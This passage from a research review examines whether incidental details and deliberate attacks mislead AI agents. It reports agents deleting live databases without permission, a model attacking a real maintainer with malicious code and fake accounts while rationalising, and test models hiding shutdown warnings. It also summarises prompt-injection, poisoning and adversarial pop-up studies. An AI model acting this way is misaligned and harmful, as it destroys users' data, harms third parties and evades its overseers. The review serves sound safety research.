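If the original article led to more installations than the plain version, its enthusiastic presentation would be responsible. If both had the same effect as a bare mention of the tool, the article probably just prompted an installation the agent was already inclined to make. Varying the factors together would show whether the article affects installations only when the agent has recommended the tool before.

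The experiment would need many runs if the failure is rare. Suppose the agent installs the tool without permission in 5% of runs with the original article and 1% with the plain one. Researchers would then need about 280 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

An obstacle such as a failed login *should* change what the agent does next, so comparing runs with and without it is not enough. Researchers also have to decide which responses are acceptable. The 65% figure therefore depends heavily on how a meltdown is defined, whereas a study of list order needs no such judgement.

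### A deleted database

A second well-documented incident began with a credential mismatch rather than a persuasive document. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that it happened on April 24, 2026, at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent (Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy used for testing. When it found the mismatch, it decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and told Railway, the company's hosting provider, to delete the volume, which held the live database.

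The deletion took nine seconds. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt what it could from payment records and emails.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, confirms that the agent used a token found on the user's machine and that nobody had told it to delete a database. The two accounts differ on why the token allowed the deletion. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the setup process did not make the choice obvious. Crane also wrote that Railway kept backups in the same volume as the data, so the deletion destroyed both. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also kept copies elsewhere, and the deletion only made the backups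 look unavailable. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported, and now delays such deletions by 48 hours.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This explanation deserves the same caution as the laboratory agent's interview, because a model can give a plausible account of its behaviour without access to what caused it. The agent's actions are clear enough without the explanation, and the mismatch did not justify deleting data or using a token meant for another purpose.

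### Hazards that agents miss

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline to find out how often an agent would make the same mistake, which a single incident can't show. Each incident was rebuilt in two versions, one with the hazard reported as the cause and one without it.

In one of the incidents, in July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database despite repeated orders to change nothing. In the rebuild of this incident, the agent had to fix a bug in a project whose tests used the live database, so running the tests erased it. In the version without this hazard, the tests used a temporary database. Current models erased the live data in about half of the runs with the hazard and in none of the 15 without it.

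Across all the rebuilds, five recent models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard, which shows that these mistakes are repeatable. Without the hazard, they caused it in at most 1% of runs. That figure is low by design, because Wang and colleagues required that even a model told to act recklessly could do no harm once they had removed the hazard.

Of the 72 incidents that caused real harm, 62 (86%) had no attacker. The accidental share of all the harm agents do may differ, because the sample contains only incidents that somebody noticed and made public. Many known attacks are also demonstrations by researchers. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) lists one in which a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data, with no documented harm to any customer. The press can also blame an agent wrongly. One headline said an AI agent had deleted a finished season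 of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

In the 62 incidents without an attacker, the agents typically did what the task required but missed an ordinary hazard, such as the shared database. This differs from being distracted by a feature of the environment or handling an obstacle badly. An agent may run the same tests whether they use the live database or a temporary one, but the consequences differ. The mistake is failing to check first which database the tests use, and an experiment that only measures changes in behaviour would miss it.

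## Do incidental details change behaviour in safety tests and other high-stakes settings?

Safety researchers often test a model by placing it in an invented workplace where it can act against its operators' wishes. These scenarios contain many details that should not matter, such as the date. If those details change what the model does, a result from one scenario may not hold in another.

In *Propensity Inference* (April 2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much such details matter. They ran 23 models in 11 environments and collected 628,653 samples. Each environment gave the model an opportunity for *unsanctioned behaviour*, meaning an action it takes on its own that breaks norms or goes against what people intended. In one, an assistant that chooses which messages a chief executive should see can hide one that recommends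 shutting the assistant down. In another, a spam filter can mark a security alert about AI as junk.

Some of this behaviour was mild. Recent Claude models, for example, sometimes counted as misbehaving because they asked the user for clarification instead of sending an urgent email.

### Twelve factors

The researchers varied twelve factors, setting each one at random and independently of the others so that they could separate their effects. They called six of the factors strategic because these would affect the decision of an AI pursuing its own goals. The other six would not change what such an AI stood to gain.

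| Strategic | Non-strategic |
|---|---|
| Whether the prompt gives the AI a goal | Instructions about avoiding misaligned actions |
| Whether that goal conflicts with what people want | Instructions to act independently or consult people |
| Whether someone plans to replace or restrict the AI | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether a person will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant filler, such as extra emails |
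| Whether the unsanctioned action would work | Date of the scenario |
| Whether people can see its reasoning | Name of the tag that marks off its reasoning, such as "thinking" or "planning" |

To measure the effects, they used logistic regression, which works with odds. If *p* is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The regression assumes that

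*p*/(1 − *p*) = exp(*b* + *c*₁(*F*₁) + … + *c*₁₂(*F*₁₂))

Here *b* is a baseline for a given model in a given environment, and *c*₁(*F*₁) is a number that depends on the value of the first factor. Changing one factor multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, the odds ratio, whatever the values of the other eleven. AISI's summary of the study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, gives an odds ratio of roughly 1.5 for a goal conflict, depending on how capable the models were. That would raise a rate of 10% to about 14%, and a rate of 50% to 60%.

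Odds ratios are useful here because the rates varied so much between environments. Rises from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by 5.2 and the second by 1.17.

### How strategic is the behaviour?

Järviniemi and colleagues then asked how much of the explanation came from the strategic factors. For each model they fitted four regressions and recorded the log-likelihood of each, a measure of how well it predicts the results. The first used only the strategic factors (*A*), the second only the non-strategic ones (*B*), the third all twelve (*C*) and the fourth none (*D*). Subtracting *D* from the others gives the improvement due to the factors, written *A*′, *B*′ and *C*′. The strategic share is

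(*A*′ − *B*′ + *C*′) / 2*C*′

Suppose *A*′ = 60, *B*′ = 50 and *C*′ = 100. Adding the strategic factors to an empty regression improves it by 60. Adding them to a regression that already contains the non-strategic factors improves it by 50, from 50 to 100. The average gain is 55 out of a total of 100, so the share is 0.55, which matches the formula (60 − 50 + 100)/200 = 0.55. Averaging over the two orders avoids favouring either group when their contributions overlap. Game theorists use the same method, the Shapley value, to divide credit among partners.

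There was too little data on six models for a reliable figure. For the other 17, the strategic share averaged slightly over half and was mostly between 30% and 70%. AISI notes that a different choice of factors might have given a different split. The share also covers only the part of the models' behaviour that the twelve factors explain.

### What is in the other half?

These results don't show that incidental details explain about half of the change in behaviour, because three of the six non-strategic factors are instructions, which *should* affect an agent. The instructions about misaligned actions and about independence had the largest effects in the non-strategic group. One version of the prompt told the model to defer to humans in difficult situations and another told it to solve problems without them, so a model that follows its operator's instructions should behave differently under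 the two.

Only the filler, the date and the tag name are incidental, and their effects were much less impressive:

- **Tag name.** The effects were very small, and only a couple were clearly different from zero. One of these involved "SCRATCHPAD_REASONING", a tag common in published safety tests, which slightly changed the behaviour of the most capable models. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate it with being tested.
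- **Filler.** More filler increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models and reduced it in Meta's. It had almost no effect on Google's models and mixed effects on OpenAI's.
- **Date.** This was not among the four factors with the largest effects, and the researchers found no notable consistency in the direction of its effects.

Filler is also the least clearly incidental of the three. In one environment, it increased the number of false security alerts shown to the model from two to six, so a model may have missed the real alert because it had more to read. Filler also had a modest effect on how often two of the three Claude 4.5 models said they suspected they were being tested. An irrelevant detail could therefore affect a safety result by making the scenario look more or less real.

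The study found larger effects from goals and instructions than from tag names. This counts against the strongest claims about incidental features. If any meaningless detail could change an agent's behaviour as much as colons changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2, a study of this size should have found large effects from tag names.

The results do not rule out large effects in particular situations. When the researchers combined environments, the regression estimated a single effect for each factor across all of them, so a tag that doubled the odds in one environment and halved them in another would appear to do nothing. For a few combinations of model and environment, the researchers also estimated how much of the variation the scenario's settings could predict. A regression with extra details of the scenario explained only about half of that predictable variation on average. Some of the rest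 may come from details that matter only in combination.

### Circular analysis

In the first versions of the environments, the models typically did nothing wrong, so the researchers changed the environments until some models did. This is common in safety research, but it can make later comparisons misleading, a problem known as circular analysis.

Suppose researchers want to know whether the threat of being shut down makes a model misbehave. They write 20 versions of a scenario with a threat and run each one 20 times. If the threat has no effect and the model misbehaves 5% of the time in every version, there is still a 79% chance that it will misbehave in three or more runs of at least one version, a rate of at least 15%. The researchers keep that version, remove the threat, run it again and see a rate of about 5%. The first rate was high by chance, but the comparison makes it look as if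 the threat tripled the rate.

Running the chosen version again with the threat in place would expose this mistake, but not a second one. The wording may really provoke the model, but only in combination with everything else in that version. Almost any change would then lower the rate, and the researchers would wrongly attribute the drop to removing the threat.

To limit bias from tuning, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each modification on random combinations of the factors and randomly chosen models, aiming to raise the average rate rather than the rate in one promising case. Some bias may remain, because they deliberately sampled certain conditions more often, such as goal conflict, which was present in 75% of samples. But they sampled dates and tag names evenly. The tuning was therefore unlikely to favour any particular date or tag name, which makes the small effect of tag names more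 believable.

Even with the precautions, the environments are not typical of ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues say it is unclear how well their results carry over to settings not tuned to produce misbehaviour.

### Typos in a message to the doctor

Medical messages are closer to ordinary use, since patients write with typos, odd spacing and strong language. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) rewrote about 200 patients' messages in nine ways and gave them to four models, including GPT-4. They recorded whether each reply recommended that the patient manage at home, visit a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

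The table shows some of the results for the question about managing at home. The researchers also sampled the original messages repeatedly and subtracted the resulting variation, so the figures are percentage points above chance.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Patient wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
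| Uncertain language ("maybe", "sort of") | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Colourful language ("wow", "really") | 12.9 | 5.9 |

Changes in tone had the largest effects on the advice, but they are also the hardest to call incidental, since a doctor might reasonably respond differently to a patient who says they "maybe" have chest pain. Extra spaces and lower-case letters carry no medical information, so their effects are better evidence that incidental details change the advice.

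The models wrongly reduced care more often on these messages, but their overall accuracy did not change, so errors in the other direction must have become rarer by a similar amount. But failing to recommend a needed visit does much more harm than recommending an unnecessary one, as Gourabathina points out in MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*.

On a second set of 1,333 cases, the models had to name the disease, and every change tested lowered their accuracy by 5 to 9 points. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.5 points when the models read the case as a written description and 7.6 points when they learned about it over several turns of conversation, so the figures don't really support Gourabathina and colleagues' conclusion that the problem is worse in conversation. The difference in results between the two sets of cases probably has more to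 do with the task.

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, tested 36 medical students and four models on similar changes. They report that the models were more sensitive to gender and style, while the students were more sensitive to AI-written summaries and conversations. The students recommended more self-management after reading those, though a summary may leave out or play down something important, which could justify a different answer.

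The comparison on style depends partly on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original message predicts the answer to the altered one. A model that said "no" to every patient would score zero even though its answer never changed, because there would be no variation to predict. These models almost always gave the same answer when asked about managing at home, so their low scores may exaggerate how unstable they were.

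All of these models are now old. Zhang and colleagues' framing results for GPT-5 suggest that the broader problem persists, but they do not show whether typos still matter.

### Simulated military crises

Incidental details could do the most damage in decisions about war. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), an early study, asked five models to recommend, in their own words, how to respond to a simulated crisis. The recommendations differed in meaning far more than rewordings of a single answer would. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent, and GPT-4 was the least.

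Some of this inconsistency may be chance. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier research in which rewording a crisis prompt changed the models' decisions, but so did running the same prompt again. The benchmark uses repeated runs and randomises the order of the possible answers.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) isolates the effect of the prompt's language. Nine models play a game in which two fictional countries compete for a resource. Each round, a country picks a level of pressure from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (launch nuclear weapons), and only one country has such weapons. The earlier moves are the same in every version, so they cannot explain a difference in the final decision. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

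The right decision should not depend on the language, so this looks like a real failure. But a model's willingness to launch in English is weak evidence of what it would advise a government, because in this game a launch destroys the opponent and wins. The researchers also presented the game as an academic exercise, because several models refused to discuss a nuclear strike directly.

Other striking changes in these simulations are better justified. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude won every nuclear crisis without a deadline but only 33% of those with one. A deadline is part of the strategic situation, and a sensible player would take it into account because it leaves a losing player less time to recover.

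Framing can also change a decision without making it extreme. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) offered models a choice between negotiating, matching the opponent's move and escalating. When the outcomes were described as losses, the models negotiated less and matched more, but they escalated only once in more than 700 decisions. Whether an incidental feature does serious harm depends on which options the model was already considering.

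### A fact that should have mattered

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and fail to respond to a detail that should change its behaviour. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking skills of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on an exercise with a defined target. The model instead tried to compromise a software project run by a real person unconnected to the exercise. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

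During the incident, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it had simply misunderstood, telling it the truth should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this with a replay:

1. They took the record of the incident up to the moment when the model was about to submit the malicious code, and condensed it into a summary. Agents on long tasks routinely work from such summaries, because the full record grows too long.
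2. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones.
3. They added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the model was on the real internet.
4. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions so that nobody could come to harm.
5. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

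After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was out of scope, but its attack rate stayed the same. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be as low as about 89%, but a much lower rate would not fit this result.

The model did respond to at least part of the summary. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs, whereas the facts that made the attack wrong had stopped none of the attacks. This fits the earlier AISI study, in which instructions had some of the largest effects.

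The replay begins after the model has planned the attack, so the same facts might have had more influence earlier. Like Mythos 5, five of the six other models in the main comparison often continued in circumstances where they said that doing so would harm a real person. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions also depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

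Mythos 5 would have passed an invariance test here, because it behaved the same way across many versions of the summary. Researchers therefore also need to check that a model acts differently when a fact that should change its action changes, using pairs of environments that differ in that fact.

In the replay, Mythos 5 also used incidental details as bad evidence. When the researchers asked it whether the maintainer was real, it often argued that the person must be simulated. In 90% of its answers it pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12% it cited the date being 2026, which was the correct year. Järviniemi and colleagues found that these invalid arguments always supported continuing the task, and they describe this as a form of motivated reasoning.

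It is therefore doubtful that the file misled the model in the way a misplaced colon might. Mythos 5 may have been inclined to continue anyway and used whatever details were available to justify doing so. To find out whether the file contributed to the attack, researchers would have to remove the file and rerun the task from a point before the model made its plan.

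## Are harmless features as damaging as deliberate attacks?

Jha and colleagues found questionable behaviour in 65% of the runs in which an agent met an ordinary error. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested prompt injections on 19 models and found that the injections worked in 19.6% of runs on average. The agents, tasks and definitions of failure all differ between the two studies, so these rates don't show that ordinary errors are more dangerous than attacks. Jha and colleagues define a meltdown broadly, whereas an attack in *INFUSE* succeeds only if the planted instruction influences what the agent does or decides.

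### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would run the same agents on the same tasks in three conditions: a clean environment, one with a harmless feature, and one with a feature an adversary chose or wrote. It would score every run by the same measure of harm, such as money lost or files destroyed. Subtracting the clean result from each of the other two would give the effects of the harmless feature and of the attack.

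Very few studies come close to comparing harmless features with deliberate attacks. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) observes that most research on the robustness of computer-using agents covers only attacks. Its own definitions show why the two kinds of result are hard to compare, since each involves different tasks. It measures robustness to ordinary disruptions, such as a lost network connection, by an agent's success on everyday tasks. Following earlier work, it defines robustness to attacks in terms of a separate set of high-risk tasks, such as ones that involve illegal behaviour. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) tests agents on both mistaken tool calls and hostile replies from tools, but it measures a different outcome for each, namely whether the agent recovers from the mistaken calls and whether it resists the hostile replies.

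The harmless condition also needs rules, because an agent that fails when the only useful button disappears has not shown poor judgement. *ENVS* (2026) sets three rules for interruptions such as notifications and other people's open windows. An interruption must not type or click in windows it did not open, must not touch the files that decide the score, and must leave the agent able to recover within a few actions.

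### Pop-ups, search results, products and chats

Ma and colleagues tested both harmless and hostile content on some of the same models. They gave ten models a total of 1,198 screenshots, each with a user's goal and something irrelevant to it.

| Distraction | Screenshots | Right action | Distracted action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pop-up box on a shop's page | 662 | Close or decline it | Do what it suggests |
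| A fake entry among search results | 250 | Click a real result | Click the fake one |
| An invented product among recommendations | 176 | Choose a real product | Choose the invented one |
| Chat messages about doing something else | 110 | Press the button the user needs | Follow the messages |

The models either saw only the screenshot, listed the clickable elements themselves before choosing, or received a list of the available actions from the researchers. The table below shows how often each model was distracted. The first column is an average over the four kinds of distraction, and the others cover pop-ups only.

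| | All kinds, screenshot only | Pop-ups, screenshot only | Pop-ups, model's own list | Pop-ups, list supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeClick | 7% | 2% | – | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 7% | 16% | 26% |
| GPT-4V | 14% | 7% | 13% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 12% | 17% | 22% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 15% | 27% | 77% | 77% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 16% | 22% | 55% | 72% |
| CogAgent | 17% | 31% | – | 53% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 21% | 16% | 30% | 76% |
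| MiniCPM | 24% | 28% | 49% | 48% |
| GLM-4V | 28% | 59% | 62% | 57% |

The kind of distraction mattered too. When GPT-4o was given only the screenshot, it clicked the fake search result 2% of the time but followed the chat messages 19% of the time.

Giving the models a list of actions removed most invalid actions, but in weaker models many of these became distracted actions instead. This shift can't fully explain GPT-4o's results, because its share of correct actions on pop-ups also fell, from 87% to 73%. When GPT-4o made its own list, that share fell to 38%, largely because it tried to use parts of the page behind the pop-up without closing it first. But the supplied list sometimes helped, as on search pages, where it cut GLM-4V's distraction rate from 36% to 3%.

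Ma and colleagues describe all this content as unrelated to the goal and not malicious, but it was more tempting than most of what an agent would meet by chance. They asked GPT-4 to write "temptations" that would draw users away from their goals and to conceal the real purpose. One example in the prompt was a false demand to verify an account, which resembles a scam more than an advertisement. The results therefore probably overstate the effect of ordinary clutter.

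For the hostile version, the researchers reworded the pop-ups' accept and refuse buttons so that accepting seemed to serve the user's goal, or refusing seemed unkind. GPT-4o's distraction rate rose from 5% to between 33% and 40%, depending on which buttons they changed. GLM-4V's went from 60% to between 58% and 71%, so the hostile wording made little difference to a model that already followed most pop-ups.

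The hostile test covered only eight goals. Judging by the percentages, each hostile version seems to have had between 24 and 45 trials, while the baseline came from 220 pop-ups, so the two conditions probably didn't use the same goals. The paper says that the attacker knew what the user wanted and the writer of the harmless content did not, but the paper's sample prompt for harmless content also includes the user's goal. The study did not measure how severe the consequences were, so closing the wrong box counts the same as buying the wrong phone.

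### The same comparison with newer models

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, provide the closest recent comparison. They added ordinary icons to screenshots without covering the element that the agent had to click. In one condition, a program chose the icons and their positions at random. In the other, a language model chose them to mislead the agent and revised its choices over five rounds of up to three attempts each. Both conditions used the same pool of icons, none of which contained a harmful message. The table shows how often at least one attempt made the agent click the wrong place, counting only screenshots that it had handled correctly without added icons.

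| | Random icons | Icons chosen to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 22% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 8% | 33% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 23% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82% | 87% |

Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern. An adversary made a large difference to the more capable agents but very little to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which handled only about 11% of the screenshots even without the icons.

These are cumulative rates over repeated attempts, so the chance of a mistake on any one attempt is lower. The two conditions didn't have exactly the same number of attempts, but the chosen icons were still more effective when Yang and colleagues compared equal numbers of icons. The effect of the random icons may be even smaller than it looks, because the agents almost never clicked on them. Agents might have made some of the same errors if they had seen the original screenshot several more times. The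 study measured wrong clicks but not their consequences.

Other kinds of harmless interference can do more damage than random icons. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran seven agents on 207 tasks with and without disturbances such as delays, pop-ups and incoming calls. Six agents used GPT-5.5 and one used Claude Opus 4.8. Every agent completed fewer tasks when disturbed, with relative losses of 14% to 79%. The share of runs without an unsafe action also fell for every agent. It fell from 98.6% to 78.6% for the Claude agent, but much less for most of the other web agents.

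Some of the 42 disturbances, such as a fake search bar, are closer to dark patterns than to incidental features. Wu and colleagues also did not test deliberate attacks, so their study shows that everyday interference can make agents less safe, but not how this compares with an attack.

### Attack results and their baselines

An attack's success rate is informative only when compared with the agent's ordinary error rate. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports both. Five agents judged claims using ten retrieved passages. Without an attack, 7.9% of their verdicts were wrong. The error rate rose to 40.2% when one passage was poisoned with false information, 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five.

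Zhan and colleagues define the drift rate as the share of an agent's verdicts that are wrong, leaving out cases in which it declined to give one. If an agent answers 50 of 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, its drift rate is 40%, although it gave a wrong answer to only 20% of the questions. Five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average drift rate of 42.5% with half the passages poisoned.

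False passages in the neutral style of a news agency misled the agents most (54.8%), followed by formal academic prose (42.4%) and hedged rumour (36.9%). An honest mistake in a news report might therefore mislead an agent just as much, though the researchers did not test this.

In a test of one harmless change of wording, agents rejected 14.5% of true claims phrased cautiously ("results suggest") and 6.8% of the same claims phrased confidently ("results prove"). This difference of about 8 points is much smaller than the 32 points that a single poisoned passage added. But the percentages imply only about 15 true claims per agent, and cautious wording can be a legitimate reason for doubt.

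Nguyen and colleagues studied attacks with more serious aims. Their agents worked at a command line on 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs and deploying software. The researchers hid one of 56 instructions in material the agent was likely to read. The instructions were to do things like leak data, alter records, gain extra privileges, disable safeguards or install untrusted software.

The full collection contains 41,824 attack trajectories, and the average success rate of 19.6% comes from the 26,220 without a defence. Success rates ranged from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview. A spending limit cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs short, so its low rate is not evidence that it resists attacks.

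A language model judged whether each attack had worked, and it missed 24 of the 60 successes that people identified in a sample. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, but the true success rate may still be higher than 19.6%. Success also depended on the agent program. When the researchers repeated 456 successful attacks in Claude Code or Codex, two widely used coding agents, only 22% worked again. Part of this drop is probably chance, since they repeated only attacks that had already worked once.

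Without an attack, the models completed 63.2% of tasks. For the 18 models with results in both conditions, the average fell to 52.7% under attack. The rate without an attack is a baseline for task completion, but attack success has no equivalent baseline, because without an attack there is no hidden instruction to obey. To compare INFUSE with the meltdown study, researchers would have to count harmful actions the same way in both, whatever prompted them.

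### Three meanings of "as bad"

Whether harmless features are as bad as attacks can mean three things. It can refer to how often each causes a failure when an agent meets it, to the worst outcome each can produce, or to the total harm each does across all use. The total depends on four quantities:

expected harm = *N* × *e* × *p* × *s*

*N* is the number of sessions, and *e* is exposure, the share of sessions in which an agent meets the feature or attack. *p* is the extra chance of failure that the feature or attack causes, compared with a clean environment, and *s* is the average harm from each such failure.

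Here is an invented example. An attack succeeds half the time, but agents meet it in only one session in 100,000. A harmless feature appears in every session and causes a failure in one session in 1,000. Over a million sessions, the results would be:

| Invented figures | Attack | Harmless feature |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which an agent meets it | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance of failure per encounter | 50% | 0.1% |
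| Expected failures | 5 | 1,000 |

The attack is 500 times as likely to cause a failure per encounter, but the harmless feature causes 200 times as many failures in total. The attack therefore does more total harm only if each failure it causes does, on average, more than 200 times as much damage. If a failure caused by the harmless feature costs $10, for example, one caused by the attack would have to cost more than $2,000.

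The answer also changes if an attacker reaches more agents. If the attack appeared on a popular website and agents met it in one session in 1,000, it would cause 500 failures instead of 5. Each failure would then need to do only twice as much damage as one caused by the harmless feature for the total damage to be equal.

An attack can succeed often without causing serious harm. In a second experiment, Zhan and colleagues planted fake research papers that cited each other in a loop. The five newer models entered the loop in 73% of runs on average, but the harm measured was wasted effort, which averaged 36% of the papers the agents visited.

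### The case that attacks are worse

Attackers can choose their victims. The order of products on a page affects an agent buying staplers in the same way as one managing a company's payroll, but a thief would target the payroll agent. Attackers can also aim for the most harmful outcome. INFUSE's hidden instructions were all designed to cause a security breach, while a biased choice from a list usually means a slightly worse purchase.

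Attackers can also learn from failed attempts. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the chosen icons had misled Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 7% of screenshots after the first round and 22% after the fifth, while random icons had misled it on about 1% and 3%. The attacker didn't need access to the target model, since icons chosen by testing them on one model worked about equally well on others.

INFUSE used fixed attack texts, so a persistent attacker might succeed more often. Nguyen and colleagues cite a public competition in which attackers found more than 8,000 successful exploits and got past all 13 models tested, some of which had defences.

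### The reply

Agents encounter harmless triggers in nearly every task, because every list has an order and every page has a layout. Even a very small effect can therefore cause many failures, and a failure rate of 0.1% would probably go unnoticed in most of the experiments described so far.

Harmless features, such as a website's sort order, can also mislead an agent without anyone gaining access to anything. By contrast, the attacker that Ma and colleagues imagined had to see the user's request and alter the page, and the one that Zhan and colleagues imagined had to influence what the agent's tools returned. Zhan and colleagues consider this easiest when agents rely on third-party tools or content that users contribute, and harder in closed systems.

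Finally, harmless triggers look like normal operation. A filter for hidden instructions will not flag a list of hotels. The resulting failures may not stand out in the agent's output either. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) examines groups of agents in which some may be hostile. Honest agents that were hurried or lazy produced work that the researchers could not distinguish from a mild adversary's. Attacks contained more unsupported statements on average, but the overlap was too large for any threshold to separate them from honest work.

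The first two points are stronger than the third, because a successful attack can also look normal. In INFUSE, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 26.3% of the time, but the model still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, slightly more often than without an attack. A user who checked only whether the task was finished would usually have missed the attack.

Defenders also benefit from harmless features being constant. A developer who discovers that an agent favours the first hotel in a list can test a correction without the list changing in response, whereas an attacker would look for a way around a new defence.

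### Which is worse?

Per encounter, attacks are worse, at least for capable agents. The best evidence is Yang and colleagues' comparison, in which the same pool of icons misled Claude Sonnet 4.6 about seven times as often when an adversary chose them. This is what one would expect, because an attacker can search for the most damaging feature, while an ordinary page contains whatever its designer happened to use. If Δ(*f*) is the extra failure rate due to feature *f*, then

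max Δ(*f*) ≥ average Δ(*f*)

for any set of features. The gap is small when an agent fails on almost everything. Some harmless features are also very powerful, such as the viewing order that decided nearly all of GPT-4.1 Nano's choices. An attacker could exploit that preference too.

Attacks also have a worse worst case than accidents, though accidents can be severe. No attacker was involved when an agent deleted PocketOS's database. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that tried to switch from one colleague's chat to another's, did not notice that the switch had failed, and sent the second person's password to the first. An attacker who controlled either agent could have caused the same damage deliberately or made it worse, for example by sending the password to someone who would use it. An agent's permissions limit the immediate damage from both attacks and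 accidents, so an agent that can delete a live database is dangerous even if nobody attacks it.

Nobody knows whether harmless features cause as much total harm as deliberate attacks, because no study has measured exposure and severity for both. Accidents probably cause more failures at present, since most of the harmful incidents that Wang and colleagues collected had no attacker. But counting incidents is a poor way to measure damage, because one large theft could do more damage than all the other incidents combined. Most of those accidents also involved hazards that were relevant to the task, so they are weak evidence about the total harm from incidental features, such as the order of a list.

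## Is it the same weakness that attackers exploit?

An attacker can use the same features that mislead agents by accident. If an agent tends to choose the first hotel in a list, a hotel owner can pay to be first. Some researchers think accidental errors and successful attacks generally have the same cause, which is that the model responds to irrelevant features. On their view, an attacker only searches deliberately for features that sometimes occur by chance. If they are right, making a model ignore harmless details should also help protect it from attacks. Otherwise, the two problems need separate remedies.

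Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, describe an attack on models that score texts, such as those that rank search results. The attack is little more than a search for typos that raise the score of an irrelevant passage. It inserts, deletes or swaps characters, and repeats, drops or swaps words, any one of which could happen by accident. At each step, a program scores 256 altered versions of the passage and keeps the best ones. It stops when the passage ranks first or after 512 steps, when it has tried about 131,000 versions.

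### Noise and attacks in image classifiers

The most precise argument that the weakness is the same concerns programs that label images. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) compares errors caused by random noise with errors caused by an attacker's tiny, carefully chosen change to an image.

Gaussian noise of size *s* adds an independent random number, with standard deviation *s*, to each of the *n* colour values in an image. The total length of the noise is about *s*√*n*. Suppose that the noise makes the classifier fail with probability *m*, which is below one half. A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then gives

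median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error ≤ −*s* × Φ⁻¹(*m*)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For *m* = 1%, Φ⁻¹(*m*) is about −2.33. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. Typical noise therefore has a length of 388*s*, yet at least half of the noisy images lie within about 2.3*s* of an error. An attacker who knows the right direction can cause an error with a change less than a hundredth as long as the noise.

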